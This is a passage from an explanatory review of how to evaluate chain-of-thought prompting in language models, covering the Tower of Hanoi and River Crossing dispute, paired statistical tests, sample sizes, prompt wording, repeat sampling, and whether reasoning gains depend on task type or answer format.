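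One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of n disks takes at least 2<sup>n</sup> − 1 moves, so 5 disks need 31 moves and 10 need 1,023. The models had to list every move, and a program checked the list.

On small puzzles, the versions without reasoning matched or beat the reasoning versions and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning versions did better. On large ones, both failed completely. The reasoning versions also wrote less reasoning as they approached the point of failure, although they had room for more. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that these models had a fundamental limit.

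Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, blamed the design of the test. His clearest objection concerned River Crossing, in which pairs of people must cross a river in a small boat without breaking a rule about who may be left together. With a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, yet the test counted every failure to solve it as a model error. According to *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a boat for k people can take N pairs across only if k is at least 4 or N is at most 2k − 1, which gives a maximum of five pairs for k = 3.

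Lawsen also argued that long Tower of Hanoi solutions could exceed the output limit. At about 10 tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 disks but not 13. But most models failed before 9 disks, and even a full 9-disk solution takes only about 5,000 tokens. Lawsen acknowledged this and suggested that the models had cut their answers short, since some wrote that they would not list every move. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) tested the Tower of Hanoi with a limit of 30,000 tokens and concluded that the limit was not the main constraint.

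Lawsen asked several models for a program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, and they produced one with high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens. He ran too few trials for a precise result, and writing a program is a different task from listing the moves. A model can reproduce a famous short program without being able to carry out thousands of moves correctly. A model that uses the right method can still fail on a long list, because one slip makes the whole answer wrong. If each token has a 99.99% chance of being right, a list of 10,000 tokens has only about a 37% chance of being flawless.

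The objections invalidate the River Crossing results for six or more pairs and weaken the claim that failure on large puzzles shows a general limit on reasoning. They do not explain the failures on mid-sized Tower of Hanoi puzzles, at least for these early-2025 models and this answer format. They also have little effect on the results for small and medium puzzles, since those puzzles were solvable and had short solutions.

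Reasoning can lower accuracy, raise it substantially or make no difference on the same puzzle, depending on the puzzle's size. An average over sizes therefore mostly reflects how many puzzles of each size the evaluator included. Comparing the versions with and without reasoning still cannot isolate the effect of written steps, because even the versions without reasoning wrote out a long list of moves, and each move could help them work out the next.

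### Reaching the answer without the chain

In November 2026, Mehrafarin and Konstas changed a hidden state, the list of numbers that represents a model's internal computation at one layer and one token. They obtained higher accuracy than chain-of-thought with about a tenth of the tokens.

Using Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, they built a separate adjustment for each question in four steps:

1. They had the model write a chain of thought and saved the hidden state at each token.
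2. They put each saved state, one at a time, into a run in which the same model had to answer directly.
3. They labelled the state "recovering" if the new answer matched the answer key and "failed" if it did not.
4. They averaged each group and subtracted half of the failed average from the recovering one, which gave a direction in the model's internal space.

They then ran the direct prompt again and turned its last hidden state towards that direction, once, before the model wrote anything. The average accuracies over the 25 tasks were as follows:

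| Model | Direct answer | Chain-of-thought | Direct prompt, steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46% | 69% | 85% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 52% | 77% | 86% |

The steered score is not a fair baseline for chain-of-thought, because the steering method uses the correct answer to each question. It tries well over a hundred states per question and builds the direction from those that worked. On a yes-or-no question that the model got wrong, any state that switches the model to the other answer counts as recovering the correct one. Chain-of-thought would also score higher if the evaluator could try it a hundred times and keep the correct attempts.

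The result also does not show that the model could have skipped the reasoning, because the saved states came from a full chain of thought that the model had computed before the short run began. The steered replies were not always direct answers. They averaged 19 tokens overall, but on GSM8K they averaged 39 for Llama and 52 for Qwen, and usually set out the calculation briefly.

In the experiment, a small steering adjustment led Llama to the correct answer on 64% of the questions it had missed with both the direct and the chain-of-thought prompt, and Qwen on 70%. A long chain is therefore not the only way to reach those answers, but nobody can yet find the right steering direction without already knowing the correct answer. When Mehrafarin and Konstas averaged the directions over a whole task, accuracy was 46% for Llama and 50% for Qwen, no better than direct answering. A first attempt to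 predict the direction from the question alone did no better.

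## How many questions, wordings and repeats does a reliable comparison need?

A comparison with a sound baseline, matching formats and accurate scoring can still mislead by chance, because the gain is measured on a limited set of questions, often with one wording of each prompt and one reply per question. Different questions, another wording or a second run would each give a somewhat different gain, and the evaluator needs to know how much it would vary.

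### Counting the questions that change

A comparison should test both methods on the same questions, so that neither gets an easier set. In this paired design, only the questions that the model gets right with one method and wrong with the other affect the gain and show whether reasoning helps or harms.

Suppose that out of n questions, chain-of-thought corrects b that the model had got wrong and spoils c that it had got right. Then:

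gain = (b − c) ÷ n

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)² ÷ n) ÷ n

The standard error shows how much the measured gain would typically vary between random sets of n questions. The measured gain plus or minus 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% confidence interval. Intervals calculated this way would contain the true gain in about 95% of such experiments.

Suppose that, on 500 questions, chain-of-thought corrects 60 wrong answers and makes 40 right answers wrong. The gain is 4.0 points and the standard error is 1.99 points, so the 95% interval runs from 0.1 to 7.9 points.

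A reader who sees only the two accuracies, say 60% and 64%, cannot calculate this interval. Treating them as results from separate sets of 500 questions gives a much wider one, from −2.0 to 10.0. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) therefore recommends publishing the paired standard error. Publishing b and c works just as well. If chain-of-thought had corrected 30 questions and spoiled 10, the gain would still be 4.0 points, but the interval would narrow to between 1.5 and 6.5.

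McNemar's test uses the same two counts. If reasoning had no overall effect, each changed question would be equally likely to be a gain or a loss, like a coin toss. The exact version of the test calculates the probability that 100 fair tosses would split at least as unevenly as 60 to 40. This probability, the p-value, is 5.7%, just above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The interval above just excludes zero because it relies on an approximation, so it is best to treat this result as borderline. The exact test is safer when few questions change, and under it even five gains and no losses would not be significant.

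Another option is the paired bootstrap. A program draws n questions at random from the original n, allowing repeats and keeping each question's two results together, then calculates the gain. It repeats this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the gains form the interval. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for simple averages, but it is useful for more complicated measures with no convenient formula for the interval.

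These methods account only for chance, so they cannot detect a scoring problem. Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, gave four models 1,140 MMLU questions with and without reasoning. Claude Haiku 4.5 gained 2.3 points with reasoning, but 35 of its direct answers were unparseable, compared with 6 of its reasoned ones. Depending on how many of these unparseable answers were correct, the true gain could be from −0.8 to 2.8 points, before allowing for chance.

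### How many questions are enough?

The number of questions needed depends on the size of the gain and on how many questions change. Let d be the share of questions whose result changes and g the true gain, both as fractions. For an 80% chance of finding a significant gain at the 5% level, the evaluator needs about:

n = 7.85 × (d − g²) ÷ g²

This is a version of Miller's formula for one answer per question in each condition. It gives these numbers of questions:

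| True gain | 20% of questions change | 40% of questions change |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 3,920 | 7,840 |
| 4 points | 970 | 1,950 |
| 10 points | 150 | 310 |

Detecting a gain half as large takes roughly four times as many questions. A few hundred questions are enough to detect the large gains common in arithmetic, but not the gains of one or two points common elsewhere. If 500 questions are used and the two prompts differ in correctness on 20% of them, an evaluator would detect a true gain of 4 points only about half the time. Miller suggests that new benchmarks contain at least 1,000 questions.

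A result that is not significant therefore does not show that reasoning has no effect. To support that claim, the evaluator should decide in advance what difference is too small to matter, such as 2 points either way, and check that the whole confidence interval falls within that range. If 20% of questions change, the check requires about 1,900 questions even when the measured gain is exactly zero.

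### Does it help on one task but not another?

If chain-of-thought produces a significant gain on task A but not on task B, that does not establish a difference between the tasks. Many papers still report such results as evidence that it helps on A but not on B. Gelman and Stern (2006) describe this as a common mistake in *The Difference Between “Significant” and “Not Significant” is not Itself Statistically Significant*.

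Take the earlier result as task A, with a gain of 4.0 points and an interval from 0.1 to 7.9. On task B, chain-of-thought corrects 50 of 500 questions and spoils 40, a gain of 2.0 points with an interval from −1.7 to 5.7. The evaluator should test the difference between the gains, which is 2.0 points. Because the tasks use different questions, its standard error comes from combining the two:

standard error of the difference = √(1.99² + 1.90²) = 2.75 points

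The interval for the difference runs from −3.4 to 7.4, so the data cannot show which task benefits more.

Even very different p-values may not indicate a real difference between two results. The blog post *It’s not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) compares two identical experiments, one with a p-value of 0.005, which most researchers would call strong evidence, and one with 0.2, which they would dismiss. Their results are only about 1.1 standard errors apart, counting the uncertainty in both.

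If the gains on two tasks have the same standard error, the standard error of their difference is about 1.4 times as large. Detecting a 4-point difference between the gains therefore takes about twice as many questions per task as detecting a 4-point gain on one task.

When two models answer the same questions, the evaluator can get a more precise comparison by pairing again. For each question, the evaluator subtracts one model's change in score from the other's, then computes the standard error from those differences.

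### What if there are many comparisons?

Testing many models and tasks produces some significant results by luck. If chain-of-thought had no effect on any of 20 unrelated tasks, the chance of at least one significant result would be 64%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so each of 20 tests would need a p-value below 0.25%. Holm's method is less strict but gives the same protection against false positives. It compares the smallest p-value with 5% divided by 20, the next with 5% divided by 19, and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

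*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) simulated four equally good models and compared every pair. Without correction for multiple comparisons, 19% of the simulated experiments contained at least one false positive, and the Bonferroni correction reduced this to 4%. When six real models answered 1,497 MMLU-Pro questions, 5 of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction and 3 after.

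Sprague and colleagues applied the Bonferroni correction to 182 comparisons, covering 14 models and 13 datasets on knowledge, common sense and reasoning in everyday language. Chain-of-thought significantly improved accuracy in 59 of them, including 26 on MMLU or MMLU-Pro. The correction set the p-value threshold at 0.027%, so a gain had to be about 3.6 standard errors to count as significant. In the 500-question example, that would be a little over 7 points. Many of the other 123 comparisons could therefore include real but smaller gains. The team tested for improvements, so the count doesn't measure how often reasoning did harm.

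### Ceilings and floors

A model that already answers nearly every question correctly has little room to improve. In Hanna and Feng's experiment, GPT-4.1 mini gained 7.3 points on MMLU, where its direct accuracy was 81.8%, but only 0.3 points on ARC-Challenge, where it started at 95.8% and could have gained at most 4.2 points.

To allow for this ceiling, an evaluator can calculate the share of errors that reasoning removed. For GPT-4.1 mini, this was 40% on MMLU (a net 83 of 207 errors) and 8% on ARC-Challenge (4 of 49). The ceiling therefore does not fully explain the smaller gain on ARC-Challenge, although some of the 49 errors there may come from flawed questions that reasoning cannot fix.

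Measuring improvement by the share of errors removed instead of percentage points can change which model appears to benefit more. A rise from 50% to 60% is twice as many points as a rise from 90% to 95%, but it removes only 20% of the errors instead of 50%. Publishing each model's accuracy with direct answering and with chain-of-thought prompting lets readers calculate either measure.

Questions can also be too hard for a useful comparison. When Sprague and colleagues gave nine models GPQA questions with solved examples in the prompt, every score was between 19.9% and 27.2%, with or without chain-of-thought. Guessing would score 25%. If a model is guessing in both conditions, reasoning was not enough to solve those questions, but it might still help with easier ones.

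### The mix of tasks can set the sign

A benchmark's average gain depends on how many questions of each kind it contains. With solved examples in the prompt, Llama 3.1 8B gained 66.3 points from chain-of-thought on GSM8K and lost 10.1 points on reading comprehension questions from the LSAT, the US law school entrance exam. If a fraction m of a benchmark's questions were like GSM8K and the rest like the LSAT questions, the average gain would be:

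average gain = 66.3 × m − 10.1 × (1 − m)

When 10% of the questions are arithmetic, the average is a loss of 2.5 points, and when 20% are, it is a gain of 5.2 points. The average switches from a loss to a gain at about 13%, although the model's performance on each kind of question stays the same.

The average gain also depends on how the tasks are weighted. Weighting the two tasks equally, regardless of size, would give an average gain of 28.1 points. A developer should weight each task by how often users will ask that kind of question. A researcher should report each task family separately, because no single set of weights suits every purpose.

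Sprague and colleagues found a hidden mix of this kind in MMLU. They separated out cases where the question or the model's reply contained an equals sign, a rough marker of mathematics. These cases accounted for as much as 95% of the total gain from chain-of-thought. Because the equals sign can come from the reply, the split partly reflects how the model answered. Sorting by the question alone, before running the model, would avoid that problem.

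### Repeating each question

A language model usually picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so it can answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time. Averaging the scores of several replies to each question reduces the uncertainty from this randomness, but not the uncertainty from the choice of questions.

Miller calculates the effect of repeated replies for a test with 198 questions, under simple assumptions about how difficulty varies. With one reply per question in each condition, the smallest difference the test can reliably detect is 13.2 points. With ten replies, it falls to 7.5. The same formula gives 7.0 for 25 replies and 6.6 for an unlimited number, so beyond about ten replies it is better to add questions.

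*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) examined many pairs of models and found that, in paired comparisons, randomness in the replies was usually larger than randomness from the choice of questions, so repeats were often worthwhile. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models typically had to differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant without pairing, and by 8 points with it. Also averaging over repeats reduced this to between 2 and 4 points.

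Collecting 25 replies to each of 198 questions gives an evaluator 4,950 replies but still only 198 independent questions. The correct method is to average the replies to each question, then calculate the standard error from the 198 averages. Treating all 4,950 replies as independent can make the standard error up to five times too small.

Counting related questions as independent also makes the standard error too small. MGSM contains 250 mathematics problems, each translated into several languages. When Miller treated all versions of a problem as one group, the standard error was 1.9 times as large as when he counted them separately. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage, it was three times as large. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, calculates standard errors for grouped and paired results.

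Some evaluators remove the randomness by setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks the most likely next token. Miller advises against this unless the model will run that way in practice, because it can change accuracy as well as variability. Suppose a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between one third and certainty across a set of true-or-false questions. Its average accuracy is 67% when sampled, but at temperature zero it always gives its likelier answer and scores 75%. If this effect differs between direct answers and chains of thought, it changes the measured gain.

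### Varying the wording

A single prompt wording can also give an unrepresentative result. Karmakar and Chatterjee cite two 2024 papers, by Sclar and colleagues and by Mizrahi and colleagues, which found that accuracy can change greatly when a prompt is rephrased or merely laid out differently. Karmakar and Chatterjee's own audit shows that this sensitivity depends on the task.

One study tested five small models with several versions of each prompt. One version put the instruction and the list of allowed answers before the text to be classified, while the others kept the instruction next to the question. Moving the instruction lowered every model's accuracy by 6 to 47 points on two tasks with short texts, sorting news by topic and judging whether a film review is positive. Llama-3.2-3B fell from 74.7% to 27.6% on the news task. The same change moved accuracy on ARC-Challenge and MMLU-Pro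 by at most 6.3 points in either direction.

An evaluator could mistake such an effect for a benefit of reasoning. If the direct prompt put the instruction first and the chain-of-thought prompt put it last, chain-of-thought prompting could appear to gain tens of points on the news task even if the reasoning did nothing. The two prompts in each pair should therefore have the same layout and differ only in the request to reason.

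Using several pairs of prompts shows how much the gain depends on wording. Suppose that n questions each get one reply per condition under each of T wordings. The uncertainty in the average gain then has three parts:

(standard error)² = Q ÷ n + W ÷ T + E ÷ (n × T)

Here Q is the variance in the gain between questions, W is the variance between wordings, and E covers everything else, including the randomness of individual replies. Adding questions does not reduce the W part, so if the gain typically varies by 3 points from one wording to another, a test with a single wording has a standard error of at least 3 points. With ten wordings, the contribution of wording to the standard error falls to about 1 point.

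Each new wording also produces new replies, which reduces random error. For a fixed number of calls, ten wordings with one reply each are therefore usually better than one wording with ten replies, unless a developer has already chosen the prompt and other wordings are irrelevant.

A few wordings may be enough to rank models by their gains, since changing only the template reversed the order of few pairs of models in the main experiment by Ariel and colleagues. To estimate the gain itself, an evaluator can start with about five wordings, measure how much the gain varies between them, and add more if W ÷ T is still a large part of the total.

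Like repeated replies, paraphrases of one question are not independent. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) handles this by bootstrapping whole questions, so that all paraphrases of a question stay together.

### When the average rises but reliability falls

Repeats also show whether a model answers a question correctly every time or only sometimes. Chain-of-thought can improve average accuracy while making the model less consistent.

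Suppose that a model answers 100 questions directly, 25 times each, and gets 40 right every time and 60 wrong every time. With chain-of-thought, it has a 95% chance of answering each of the 40 correctly and a 30% chance on each of the other 60. The probability of getting one of the 40 right all 25 times is 0.95<sup>25</sup>, or 28%. The expected results are:

| Measure | Direct answer | Chain-of-thought | Gain |
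|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 40% | 56% | 16 |
| Questions right in most of the 25 replies | 40% | 41% | 1 |
| Questions right in all 25 replies | 40% | 11% | −29 |

The same replies show a large benefit, almost no effect or a large harm, depending on the measure.

Meincke and colleagues found this kind of reversal in real models in their 2025 report. They used GPQA Diamond, a 198-question subset of GPQA, and asked each question 25 times with an instruction to answer directly, without any explanation or thinking, and 25 times with the instruction "Think step by step."

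Five of the eight models had no built-in reasoning mode. All five had higher average accuracy with chain-of-thought:

- Gemini 2.0 Flash gained the most, 13.5 points, but the share of questions it answered correctly all 25 times fell significantly.
- Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 11.7 points, and its share of always-correct questions rose by 10.1 points. It was the only one of the five to improve significantly on both measures.
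- GPT-4o also gained on average, with no significant change in its always-correct share.
- Gemini 1.5 Pro gained on average, but its always-correct share fell by 17.2 points, a net loss of 34 questions.
- GPT-4o mini gained 4.4 points, which was not significant, and its always-correct share fell significantly.

Meincke and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps with difficult questions but introduces occasional errors on easy ones. These errors probably occur because a chain of thought contains hundreds of randomly sampled tokens, any of which can lead to a wrong answer, while a direct answer contains only a few.

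A test with 198 questions could easily miss a gain of 4 points, so GPT-4o mini may still benefit from chain-of-thought prompting. Showing that it gains less than Claude 3.5 Sonnet would require testing the difference between their gains.

The other three models reasoned before every reply, so the study measured the effect of asking them to reason further. Average accuracy rose by 2.9 points for o3-mini and 3.1 for o4-mini, and fell by 3.3 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The share of questions that Gemini answered correctly in every reply fell by 13.1 points. The share that o4-mini answered correctly in most of its replies rose by 5.6 points.

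Chain-of-thought prompting also increased response times, by 35 to 600% (about 5 to 15 seconds) for models without built-in reasoning and by 20 to 80% (about 10 to 20 seconds) for reasoning models.

When the baseline was the bare question instead, many models reasoned anyway, and asking them to think step by step made little difference. The direct condition had no length limit, so its answers may have included some reasoning too.

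The right measure depends on how people will use the model. Average accuracy suits a service that answers each question once and can tolerate some errors. If the service takes a vote among several replies, the share of questions answered correctly in most replies is closer to what users would experience. The share answered correctly every time suits a task in which a single failure is serious, but it falls as the number of repeats rises, so both conditions need the same number of repeats. Choosing the measure before seeing the results prevents the evaluator from picking one that supports a preferred conclusion.

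Consistency can also be defined in more than one way. Hanna and Feng rotated the answer options and measured the share of questions on which a model's choice changed at least once. Reasoning reduced this share from 20% to 13% for GPT-4.1 mini on MMLU. For Llama 3.1 8B, reasoning raised accuracy by 6.5 points but reduced the share only from 55% to 53%.

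## Does it help on mathematics and logic, or on questions with open answers?

Studies of chain-of-thought prompting usually find large gains on mathematics and logic and small ones on common sense and factual knowledge. The common explanation is that mathematics takes several steps of working, while recall takes none. But mathematics problems also usually require the model to produce a number, whereas most knowledge tests offer a short list of answers. An evaluator who compares GSM8K with CommonsenseQA therefore changes both the amount of working needed and the answer format.

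The two explanations lead to opposite advice for some users. If the benefit of written reasoning depends on the kind of work, a model answering open-ended factual questions gains little from it, while a model answering multiple-choice arithmetic questions needs it. If the benefit depends on the answer space, the reverse is true.

### What 110 papers reported

The main evidence comes from Sprague and colleagues, who combined a survey of published results with their own experiments. They searched 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences. From 110 of these, they extracted 1,218 comparisons between chain-of-thought and direct answering. They sorted the tasks into 14 categories by the kind of work each required, without regard to the scores.

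Chain-of-thought raised accuracy by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks (such as sorting words or tracking objects as they move), 12.3 points on mathematics and 6.9 points on logic. In the other categories together, it raised accuracy by 0.7 points, from 56.1% to 56.8%.

Several of the exceptions contained hidden calculation. Navigate, a BIG-Bench Hard task, counts as spatial reasoning, but the model solves it by adding up steps. In Moral Scenarios, an MMLU subject, the model must judge two separate situations and then choose the option that matches both judgments.

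As an earlier section described, few published comparisons stop the model from reasoning in its direct answer, and such reasoning is most common on harder mathematics. A survey of these comparisons is therefore more likely to understate the gains on mathematics than to overstate them.

### Fourteen models on the same tasks

In their own experiments, Sprague and colleagues tested 14 models from 2023 and 2024, ranging from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 20 datasets. Direct answers almost always began within the first 60 characters of the reply, which left little room for reasoning. The table shows averages over all 14 models, without solved examples in the prompt. The last column, calculated from the others, adjusts for some categories having more room to improve.

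| Category | Direct answer | Chain-of-thought | Gain | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 22.6% | 50.2% | 27.6 | 36% |
| Symbolic | 45.2% | 56.1% | 10.9 | 20% |
| Knowledge | 73.3% | 77.5% | 4.2 | 16% |
| Soft reasoning | 58.3% | 60.3% | 2.0 | 5% |
| Common sense | 74.8% | 75.7% | 0.9 | 4% |

The team uses "soft reasoning" to mean questions in everyday language that need more than a simple inference, such as questions about murder mysteries or reading passages from a law school entrance exam.

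High starting scores explain little of the difference. Accuracy without reasoning was almost the same on common sense and knowledge questions, but reasoning removed four times as large a share of the errors on knowledge questions.

Chain-of-thought may raise scores on symbolic questions partly by correcting a model's bias towards one label, as well as by improving its logic. ContextHub's answer options are true, false and neither, so guessing would score about 33%. On its simplest deductive questions, Llama 3.1 8B scored 23.3% with direct answers and 50.7% with chain-of-thought, and every reply contained a readable answer. The direct score is worse than guessing, probably because the model favoured a label that was often wrong.

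### Setting up a problem and working it out

Sprague and colleagues separated planning from execution to find out which part of the work benefits from chain-of-thought. In one GSM8K problem, Courtney counts 48 people and Kelly thinks this is 20% too high. Planning is working out that 48 must be divided by 1.2, and execution is doing the division to get 40.

In the planning conditions, the model first translated the problem into a formal plan, which was a Python program for arithmetic and a set of logical rules for ContextHub. It then answered at once, worked through the plan step by step, or handed the plan to a program that solved it exactly. GPT-4o mini, with solved examples in the prompt, scored as follows:

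| Condition | GSM8K | GSM8K with larger numbers | ContextHub, simple deduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 32.8% | 12.3% | 44.3% |
| Plan, then immediate answer | 39.3% | 17.4% | 56.2% |
| Plan, then worked steps | 92.0% | 51.5% | 63.2% |
| Ordinary chain-of-thought | 94.2% | 52.2% | 59.2% |
| Plan, then exact solver | 90.5% | 70.4% | 90.7% |

On GSM8K, having the model write a plan before answering added 6.5 points, and working through the plan added another 52.7, so most of the gain in arithmetic comes from execution. The plan was also extra text about the problem, so extra tokens without intermediate results seem to help little here.

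The logic puzzles fit this account less well. On ContextHub, the plan alone added 11.9 points and the worked steps added only 7.0 more, so most of this model's gain came from stating the rules clearly.

The exact solver was far better than chain-of-thought on problems with large numbers and on ContextHub, but slightly worse on ordinary GSM8K problems, where the arithmetic is easy. It also depends on a correct translation of the problem. On FOLIO, a set of logic problems in more natural language, the solver could not run 25.1% of GPT-4o mini's plans. Even with random guesses filling in for the missing answers, the method scored 62.6%, compared with 70.4% for chain-of-thought.

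### Why written steps could help

One theory is that written steps lift the limit, described in the first section, on how many steps a model can take in sequence. Pan and colleagues describe a proof by Merrill and Sabharwal that a model of fixed depth cannot solve every problem whose chain of dependent steps grows with its size. One example is deciding whether two points in a network are connected. (The proof relies on a standard conjecture in complexity theory.)

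Some parts of models seem to carry results from one written step to the next. Pan and colleagues report that small models trained on step-by-step tasks develop "iteration heads", components that use the step just written to produce the next one.

If this theory is right, chain-of-thought prompting should help more when a problem has more steps that depend on earlier ones. The 2022 results for the largest PaLM model are consistent with this, since the prompting helped a lot on the multi-step problems in GSM8K but not on one-step problems.

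A second theory concerns what the model saw in training. Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why Think Step by Step?*, start from the observation that texts usually mention closely related things together and distant things apart. Suppose that A makes B 90% likely, and that B is 10% likely without A. B affects C in the same way, and A is present half the time. The training texts mention A with B and B with C, but never A with C. Asked directly how likely C is given A, the model has nothing to go on except how common C is overall, which is 50%. If it considers B first, it can combine two relationships that it knows:

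probability of C given A = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

Prystawski and colleagues proved that reasoning through the intermediate variable reduces bias in simple chains like this one. They also trained small language models on artificial data and found that intermediate steps helped only when each training example contained a cluster of closely related variables.

This theory explains why chain-of-thought helps so little with recall, since a question such as which country a city is in often appears next to its answer in the training data. It also predicts gains outside mathematics, on questions that combine facts rarely mentioned together. The evidence for that is mixed. On StrategyQA, which has yes-or-no questions of this kind, the average gain across the 14 models was 4.3 points. On MuSiQue, which also combines facts but requires a short written answer, chain-of-thought lowered accuracy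 by 1.2 points on average.

One reason may be that models often skip the intermediate fact. Pan and colleagues describe experiments in which a model linked the first and last items of a chain directly, because the two were associated in its training data. When the researchers excluded questions that allowed this shortcut, accuracy without written steps fell by nearly a factor of three. A benchmark with many such questions would show little gain from written steps, even if they help on questions without the shortcut.

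### Could the answer space explain the difference?

Neither theory includes an effect of answer format, but the datasets cannot rule one out, because format largely overlaps with subject. Three of the four datasets that Sprague and colleagues classed as mathematical require free-form answers, while all nine commonsense and knowledge datasets are multiple-choice or true-or-false.

Lists of answers reduce measured gains because they reward guessing. Suppose that a model solves a share s of the questions and guesses among k options on the rest. Then:

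accuracy = s + (1 − s) ÷ k

gain in accuracy = (1 − 1 ÷ k) × gain in s

Suppose a model guesses at random whenever it can't solve a question. If reasoning lets it solve another 40% of the questions, its accuracy rises by about 40 points on questions with free answers, 30 points on questions with four options and 20 points on yes-or-no questions.

Guessing can therefore reduce a measured gain by at most half. Doubling the average gain on common sense gives 1.8 points, compared with an average gain of 36.8 on the three free-answer mathematics datasets. But the formula is a simplification, because a list of options also lets a model eliminate some of them, work backwards from them, or recognize an answer it could not recall. Any of these could change how much written reasoning adds.

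The symbolic datasets are better evidence, because Sprague and colleagues class all of them as multiple-choice or a choice of three labels, and they still gained 10.9 points. Results from a single model make the same point. These are gains for Llama 3.1 70B:

| Kind of question | Answer chosen from a list | Free answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 23.8 (MMLU-Pro, mathematics) | 41.6 (MATH) |
| Facts and common sense | 0.5 (five commonsense datasets) | 1.8 (MuSiQue) |

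The gain varies far more down a column than along a row. Ariel and colleagues found a result similar to the bottom right cell with newer models, measuring a median gain of only 0.7 points on HotpotQA, which also asks for facts in free text. But the cells contain different questions of different difficulty, so the comparison is suggestive rather than controlled.

On GPQA, the only multiple-choice dataset in the mathematical group, the models scored close to chance with and without chain-of-thought, as the previous section noted. A benefit could not have shown up there, so the average gain of 0.1 points is not a counterexample.

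### What the equals sign shows

MMLU allows a cleaner test because every question has four lettered options. Sprague and colleagues split its questions by whether an equals sign appeared in the question or in the model's chain of thought. They chose this rule after training a simple classifier to predict where chain-of-thought would correct a wrong answer, and finding that the full classifier did no better than the equals sign alone.

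For GPT-4o, 10.3% of the MMLU cases contained an equals sign, and they contributed 2.4 of the 4.2 points gained from chain-of-thought prompting. That is a gain of about 23 points on those cases and 2 points on the rest. On MMLU-Pro, the same calculation gives gains of 39 points and 1 point.

The share of the chain-of-thought gain on MMLU that came from questions with an equals sign varied between models, from 9.8% for Llama 2 7B to 100% for Qwen 2 7B, with a median of 62%. The 95% figure is therefore near the top of the range. On MMLU-Pro, which has many more calculations, the median was 89%.

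Splitting results by whether an equals sign appears can mislead, because the sign can come from the model's reply rather than the question. Suppose a model answers 40% of 100 arithmetic questions correctly without reasoning. With chain-of-thought, it writes an equation for 70 of them and gets 63 of those right. On the other 30, it rambles without writing an equation and gets 9 right. If direct accuracy was 40% in both groups, chain-of-thought raises accuracy by 50 points where the sign appears and lowers it by 10 points where it doesn't. The split suggests two kinds of question, but all 100 are the same kind, and the groups differ in how well the model reasoned.

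MMLU's subject labels avoid this problem because they were assigned before any model answered. With chain-of-thought prompting, Llama 3.1 8B rose from 46.8% to 88.4% on elementary mathematics and from 39.6% to 71.5% on high-school mathematics, while its score on MMLU as a whole rose by about 5 points. Sprague and colleagues list only the three subjects where reasoning removed the largest share of errors, so these are extreme cases. They still show that reasoning can raise mathematics accuracy by 30 or 40 points on multiple-choice questions with four options.

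### The same questions in three forms

A more direct approach keeps the questions and changes only the answer format. Lei and colleagues did this with MMLU and MMLU-Pro questions that have numerical answers. One question asks for the area of a rectangle that is twice as long as it is wide and has a diagonal of 5√5. The multiple-choice version offers 2500, 2, 50 and 25, the yes-or-no version asks whether 50 is correct, and the open version gives no candidates.

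With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-32B scored 78.9% on the yes-or-no form, 77.8% on the multiple-choice form and 52.6% on the open form. These are not direct-answer scores, because the model still reasoned visibly in 37% of its yes-or-no replies, 87% of its multiple-choice replies and 90% of its open ones. The low open-form score therefore doesn't show that a model needs reasoning most when it has no list to choose from.

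The strict request, to answer without any reasoning, is a better baseline. The next table compares the two conditions for both models the team tested. The last column gives the share of replies to the strict request that contained only an answer.

| Model and form | Reasoning mode off | Strict request | Difference | Bare answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, yes or no | 78.9% | 69.6% | 9.3 | 100% |
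| Qwen3-32B, multiple-choice | 77.8% | 52.9% | 24.9 | 94.1% |
| Qwen3-32B, open | 52.6% | 40.4% | 12.2 | 82.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, yes or no | 81.2% | 60.4% | 20.8 | 99.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, multiple-choice | 72.1% | 53.8% | 18.3 | 63.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, open | 50.3% | 48.6% | 1.7 | 13.4% |

Neither model benefited most on the open form. Qwen3-4B's small difference there is weak evidence, because the model did not follow the strict request in most of its open replies. Qwen3-32B mostly followed it, and lost twice as much accuracy on the multiple-choice form as on the open form.

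The open scores are probably too low in both conditions. An open answer had to equal the known value exactly to count as correct, so an answer rounded to a different number of digits would fail even if it was close enough to identify the right option. This strict marking would shrink the difference in the second-to-last column. Even so, these results don't support the idea that mathematics gains from reasoning because its answers are open.

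Lei and colleagues also turned MMLU questions of all kinds into yes-or-no questions, which provides a rough comparison between task families. This table gives the gain from turning the reasoning mode on, measured against the strict request:

| Model | Questions | Yes or no | Multiple-choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | All kinds | 4.0 | 6.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | Numeric | 11.6 | 19.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | All kinds | 10.9 | 8.2 |
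| Qwen3-4B | Numeric | 21.6 | 13.0 |

Numeric questions gained more from chain-of-thought prompting in every case. The sets also differ in difficulty, since some of the numeric questions come from MMLU-Pro. The set with all kinds of questions includes some calculations too.

### One solved example can reverse the result

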